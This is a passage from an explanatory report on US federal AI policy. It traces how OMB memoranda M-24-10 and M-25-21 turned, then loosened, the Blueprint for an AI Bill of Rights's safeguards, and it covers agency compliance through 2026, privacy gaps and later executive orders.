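| Notice and explanation | Public description of the AI; notice to people after adverse decisions | No new duty to explain an individual decision |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Opt-out, human review and possible remedy | Only where practicable; no opt-out where AI is used solely against fraud or in criminal investigations |

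Of the Blueprint's principles, M-24-10 covered data privacy least. OMB excluded the privacy of data that goes into an AI system from the risks the memo addressed, and left it to existing policy. The benefits agency would have to record that it had taken data from claimants' social media and explain why the data was relevant, but M-24-10 itself did not prohibit collecting it.

OMB's memo M-24-10 did not add a duty to explain decisions made with AI. It told agencies to obey "any existing obligations" to give explanations, and described a good explanation in a footnote. Under the memo alone, the denial letter had to disclose that AI had contributed and tell the claimant how to contact the agency, but it did not have to mention the wage record for March.

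OMB restored the opt-out that Biden had left off his list. Nextgov/FCW had described the draft as only encouraging agencies to offer one, but Young's final version required them to, with exceptions. For example, the White House said airport travelers would be able to decline facial recognition.

The Blueprint itself remained optional. In M-24-10, OMB named it, along with the NIST framework and international standards, only as a source of "additional best practices" that agencies could adopt.

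### A diagnostic tool in a veterans' hospital

Harris gave reporters the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs. If the department wanted AI to help its doctors diagnose patients, she said, it would first have to demonstrate that the AI "does not produce racially biased diagnoses" (Washington Technology, *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use*, 2024).

If the tool looked for tumors in scans, all fifteen practices would normally apply, because diagnosis is on both of OMB's lists. The VA would record where the training scans came from and whether they represented its patients. It would then test the tool in conditions like those in its hospitals and compare the results for different groups. If the tool found 92 of every 100 tumors in white veterans but 81 in Black veterans, the VA would have to investigate and reduce the gap, perhaps by having the developer add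 more scans from Black patients. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the tool for decisions. Where practicable, a patient could ask for a doctor to read the scan without the tool.

Harris made the test sound simpler than it was. OMB asked agencies to look for "significant disparities" and to mitigate those that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity. It did not say how large a disparity had to be to count as significant, so the VA would have had to decide whether a gap between 92 and 89 was acceptable.

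Her example also involved a tool that helps doctors. If a doctor always reads the scan first and uses the software only as a second check, the VA's chief AI officer could conclude that the software's output is not a principal basis for the diagnosis, in which case the minimum practices would not apply.

OMB based its rules on how agencies used AI rather than on the software itself. It noted that testing a program that summarizes text would be very different depending on whether the agency used it on news articles or on applications for veterans' benefits. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, law and technology scholars at Berkeley, consider this focus on uses one of the administration's two most underappreciated changes to AI governance. They argue that the other was the Blueprint, because it made people's rights the subject of a debate that experts had dominated.

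In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) trace M-24-10 back to the Blueprint through EO 14110 and, before that, a February 2023 order on algorithmic discrimination. Like Friedler, Mulligan was an insider; the article discloses that she was a senior technology official at OSTP in 2023 and 2024. She and Bamberger clearly approve of the results. For example, they list explanations of adverse decisions among M-24-10's requirements, although OMB only repeated existing duties.

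Alone, the sequence they describe would be weak evidence that the Blueprint influenced the contents of OMB's memorandum, since Congress had required OMB to issue one whether or not OSTP published anything. But the clause in EO 14110 and Miller's interview make that influence hard to doubt.

### Objections

On the day Young issued the memorandum, EPIC said it went further than most US rules on AI but still had serious gaps. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) named three: the "principal basis" test, weak oversight of waivers, and national security.

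The first is probably the most important. The benefits agency could stop sending automatic denials and instead show the score to a caseworker, who makes the decision. Even if the caseworker had 200 files to get through that day and nearly always followed the score, the agency could still say that the caseworker's judgment was the principal basis for each denial.

OMB did not defend the phrase in its response to comments, where it noted that some people thought its definitions were already too broad and would cover harmless uses. The list of presumed uses does make the software harder to exempt. It covers AI that "significantly influence[s]" decisions on eligibility, so the chief AI officer would need a documented risk assessment to take the software off the list and would have to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. But the officer would still apply the principal basis test in making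 that decision.

Commenters had suggested putting time limits on waivers, disclosing them publicly or abolishing them. OMB chose disclosure. Chief AI officers had to certify each year that their waivers were still valid, and agencies had to publish a summary of each one with its justification, as far as the law allowed. This made a bad waiver easier to notice, but the officer granting it still had a conflict of interest because they worked for the agency that wanted to use the AI.

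OMB said it had to leave national security systems out of M-24-10 because Biden had reserved them for a separate memorandum, which the White House issued in October 2024. Mulligan and Bamberger call that memorandum's rules similarly robust and note that the rules banned some uses outright. Commenters also worried that agencies would call an immigration or policing tool a national security system to escape M-24-10. OMB replied that federal law limits the use of that label and that agencies should not apply it lightly, but OMB added no new check.

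OMB also declined to ban any use of AI, including predictive policing and emotion recognition, which some commenters wanted banned. It preferred to make agencies weigh the benefits and risks of each use. It would not promise to penalize agencies that broke the rules, for example through their budgets.

### The first compliance plans

Agencies had to do much of this work with existing staff. When reporters asked what resources were available, a senior official pointed to a new council of chief AI officers and to cooperation within agencies, according to Washington Technology. The administration had asked Congress for at least $3 billion for AI in government in the 2025 fiscal year and hoped to hire 100 AI specialists by the summer.

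Agencies' first compliance plans were due in late September 2024. FedScoop called them a "first glimpse" of how the government intended to meet OMB's requirements. The Small Business Administration's page for its plan, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), is dated October 2. The plans described intentions, so they could not show whether a particular system was accurate or fair. The safeguards were due on December 1, seven weeks before a new president revoked EO 14110.

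## Revocation and replacement, 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office. He had promised to do so during the campaign, and the Republican platform had called the order "dangerous". The revoking order canceled nearly 80 of Biden's executive actions, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). The law firm Wiley gave the revoking order's title as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

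M-24-10 remained in effect after Trump revoked EO 14110. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memorandum on buying AI. He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110. If agencies couldn't immediately undo an objectionable rule, they were to grant whatever exemptions it allowed. Under M-24-10, those exemptions would have been waivers.

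OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on April 3, 2025, about ten days late. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint, had told Nextgov/FCW that if OMB's earlier memorandum were revoked, "we will have no protections at all". This was too pessimistic, partly because Congress had passed a law in 2020 requiring OMB to have a memorandum of some kind. M-25-21 cites that law as the reason it was issued.

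### What happened to the Blueprint itself

Nobody seems to have formally withdrawn the Blueprint. The review in EO 14179 covered only actions taken under EO 14110, which came a year after OSTP published the Blueprint. Neither EO 14179 nor M-25-21 mentions it.

The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website on January 20, according to a post from the next day, *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). Its removal doesn't by itself show a deliberate withdrawal, because each new administration replaces the whole site and the National Archives keeps the old one. Archived documents can still be in force. In M-25-21, for example, OMB tells agencies to keep following Circular A-130, its general policy on managing federal information, and links to a copy on the archived Biden site.

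The claim that the administration "abandoned" the Blueprint is true only in a limited sense. The paper had no legal force, so Trump could not repeal it. He ended the president's instruction to base agency rules partly on it, and OMB dropped the line in M-24-10 that recommended it as a source of additional best practices. OMB still encourages agencies to develop their own practices consistent with current policy, so an official at the benefits agency may test software as OSTP advised, but has nothing from the White House to cite when asking for the money.

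By September 2025, lawyers were writing about the Blueprint as history. In *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment*, Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) place it in a "risk conscious, safety-first framework" that they say the Biden administration built in response to ChatGPT, although the Blueprint came out almost two months before ChatGPT.

### What M-25-21 kept and what it dropped

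OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things. The first three correspond to the Blueprint's three kinds of effect, in the same order, but OMB removed "equal opportunities" from the second, which covers areas such as education, housing and employment.

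The table compares the safeguards in the two memoranda.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Required; an agency without access to the code or data can test by querying the system |
| Impact assessment | Required; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Required, with an analysis of costs and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
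| Independent review | By someone in the agency outside the development team | The same |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with "periodic" human review where feasible |
| Training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities, reduce them, and stop if unlawful discrimination remains | No separate test; the assessment and monitoring must consider civil rights |
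| Notice | Public description of the AI; notice of adverse decisions | No general duty |
| Opting out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot programs, "when possible" |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | "When appropriate" |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Granted by the agency's chief AI officer | The same |

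The benefits software in the earlier example wrongly denies valid claims from women more than twice as often as those from men. M-24-10 required the agency to look for that gap, while M-25-21 requires it to write about the software's potential impact on civil rights and describe how it would mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination. A careful official would compare the error rates for men and women, but an agency could complete the assessment without doing so. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to "post-hoc remedies and appeals". This slightly overstates the change, since the agency must still finish the assessment before it deploys the system.

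The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal. The claimant with the wrong wage record can still ask for a human review, but the agency no longer has to disclose that software helped decide the claim. Claimants who don't know that a computer matched their name to another person's wages will find it harder to say what went wrong.

Notice and opting out remain only in a new exemption for pilot programs. An agency can run a pilot without the minimum practices if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. When possible, the agency must let people choose whether to take part and give them enough notice to make an informed decision. A claimant may therefore have more choice while the agency is testing the software than after the agency adopts it.

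The standard for waivers did not become more permissive, at least on paper, although Langevin also thinks it did. OMB kept the same two grounds for a waiver, and agencies must still report each waiver and publish a summary.

M-25-21 loosened the process for deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer made this decision. Now another agency official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing, though the chief AI officer can overrule it. OMB also weakened its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The M-24-10 list covered software that significantly influenced a decision on benefits. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes a use to be high-impact only if the AI already "serves as a principal basis" for the decision, which is the question the presumption was supposed to help settle.

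### The reasons for the change

Trump wrote in EO 14179 that he wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The officials who presented M-25-21 talked more about bureaucracy. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said in *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025) that agencies had a "widening gap" in adopting AI because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), chief AI officers were to become "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy.

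M-24-10 is hard to blame for slow adoption, because reported AI uses nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024 at the 11 agencies GAO examined, and its safeguards weren't due until December 2024. Agencies may still have adopted AI more slowly than private companies did, or more slowly than they would have without the coming rules.

The administration claimed in the same fact sheet to "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", as quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government’s new AI use, procurement standards*. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that OMB had kept the chief AI officers and the risk management rules, and FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* also found that much appeared similar. The continuity view is about right for officials who have to fill in the forms, but claimants would notice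 more of a change, because they would have dealt directly with two of the safeguards, notice and the opt-out.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, criticized the revocation in a statement reported in MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. She said that Biden's order was largely in line with Trump's own first-term priorities and that agencies had already put significant time into carrying it out.

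Langevin's more practical objection is that agencies given more discretion need the staff to use it well. The Department of Homeland Security has central offices and its own framework for deciding which systems are risky. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small criminal justice agency, was still developing its procedures. A mistake by either agency's software could seriously affect someone's life.

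### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. Early signs suggested some would be late. After the September 30, 2025, deadline for publishing compliance plans, FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies.

FedScoop then asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline. In the resulting article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs comes out fairly well. It had filled in the compliance information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. This is close to the example Kamala Harris gave when she announced M-24-10. It suggests that the rules made at least one department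 examine many systems, though the inventory can't show how good the tests were.

Elsewhere, the results were patchy:

- NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed an unfinished independent review.
- The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.
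- Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories.

The missing Homeland Security inventory matters most. The department's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. OMB presumes this use is high-impact when the match is a principal basis for an agency's action. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept that as an excuse. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, noted that agencies had been working on broadly similar practices since March 2024.

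Few agencies used waivers. The only waiver FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers if they could reclassify a system instead.

### Hiring and the "principal basis" test

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer generally doesn't qualify as high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the advice was for "overly cautious" agencies that assumed any AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

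OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI tool could summarize and assess candidates, recommend whether to hire them and strongly influence who gets the job without the agency having to test it for errors. EPIC had warned about the same loophole in 2024.

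OPM's condition requires independent review, which an overloaded hiring manager who nearly always follows the software isn't providing. On OPM's own reasoning, that use should count as high-impact. But the agency itself decides whether the review is real, and it may not have enough people for a real one. In October, an Agriculture Department IT official said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If other agencies are in the same position, OPM's argument covers fewer systems than those agencies will want it to.

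### Privacy

M-24-10 covered data privacy less than any other Blueprint principle, and M-25-21 did little to change that. OMB again excluded the privacy of data that goes into an AI system from its definition of AI risks.

GAO examined the result in March 2026. Its auditors had gathered 12 experts for a three-day panel and selected ten of the privacy challenges the experts identified, leaving out three that OMB guidance could not reasonably address. One challenge is that removing data to protect people can make a system perform worse. For instance, if the benefits agency deleted claimants' addresses, it would reveal less about them but might more often mistake one person for another with the same name.

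GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of the ten: improving the skills of federal staff and expanding AI with privacy protections in place. OMB also hadn't specified which known privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO made two recommendations, which OMB could meet by updating its guidance or by helping agencies share what they had learned. OMB did not comment on the draft.

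The Privacy Act of 1974 still limits what agencies can do with personal records, and a 2002 law requires privacy assessments of their systems. But neither law was written with AI in mind, and the Blueprint's more specific ideas, such as collecting only strictly necessary data, do not appear in either OMB memorandum.

### The NIST framework and state laws

The administration treated the NIST framework differently from the Blueprint, evidently considering it worth revising. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change. Republicans in Congress had preferred the framework to the Blueprint in 2023.

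Trump could not revoke state laws. The January 2025 post that reported the Blueprint's removal from the website also credited it with influencing state legislation. Colorado's 2024 AI law is a plausible example. It uses OSTP's term, "algorithmic discrimination", and defines it in similar words, as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people on grounds such as race or disability. The resemblance suggests borrowing, though Colorado's lawmakers could have taken the wording from another source.

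In December 2025 Trump criticized the Colorado law in Executive Order 14365. Taft's *Executive Order 14148* lists the order's title as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Trump wanted a single national framework to replace state rules he considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade Congress or the courts to override it.

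### What Nextgov/FCW covered

Route Fifty's January 2025 story on the revocation relied on Nextgov/FCW's earlier interview with Venkatasubramanian. The story identified him as a former OSTP official and described the guardrails agencies stood to lose, but it didn't mention the Blueprint. The omission was reasonable for agency readers, since the binding rules were in M-24-10. In April, Nextgov/FCW reported that advocacy groups were watching how the administration would carry out the new memoranda, according to the summary in PubKGroup's *Industry Awaits How OMB AI Guidance on Paper Will Be Implemented*.

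By mid-2026 Nextgov/FCW was also covering policy on the most powerful AI models and national security. In May it reported that the National Security Agency would have a role in overseeing these models. Trump signed the executive order on them in June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that OSTP, NIST and other agencies would have 60 days to set up a process for evaluating advanced models, and that the National Security Agency would then decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". The process would be classified, whereas in 2022 OSTP had asked for evaluations that the public could read.

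On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as part of what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called "the Era of Super Intelligence". Six AI companies signed an accord with him. Nextgov/FCW's report, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), highlighted the vice president's praise for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Its headline and summary don't mention the Blueprint.

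*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, as the Blueprint was, and covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those controls could prevent some harm to the public, but they are promises about how companies run themselves. OSTP's Blueprint instead set out what people affected by a decision should be able to know, refuse or appeal.

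Nextgov/FCW continued to cover requirements for agencies and their suppliers. Three days later, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, would introduce AI-specific purchasing rules on October 19. The article added that the rules included changes some industry groups had requested. OSTP had once considered using the government's purchasing power to enforce the Blueprint.
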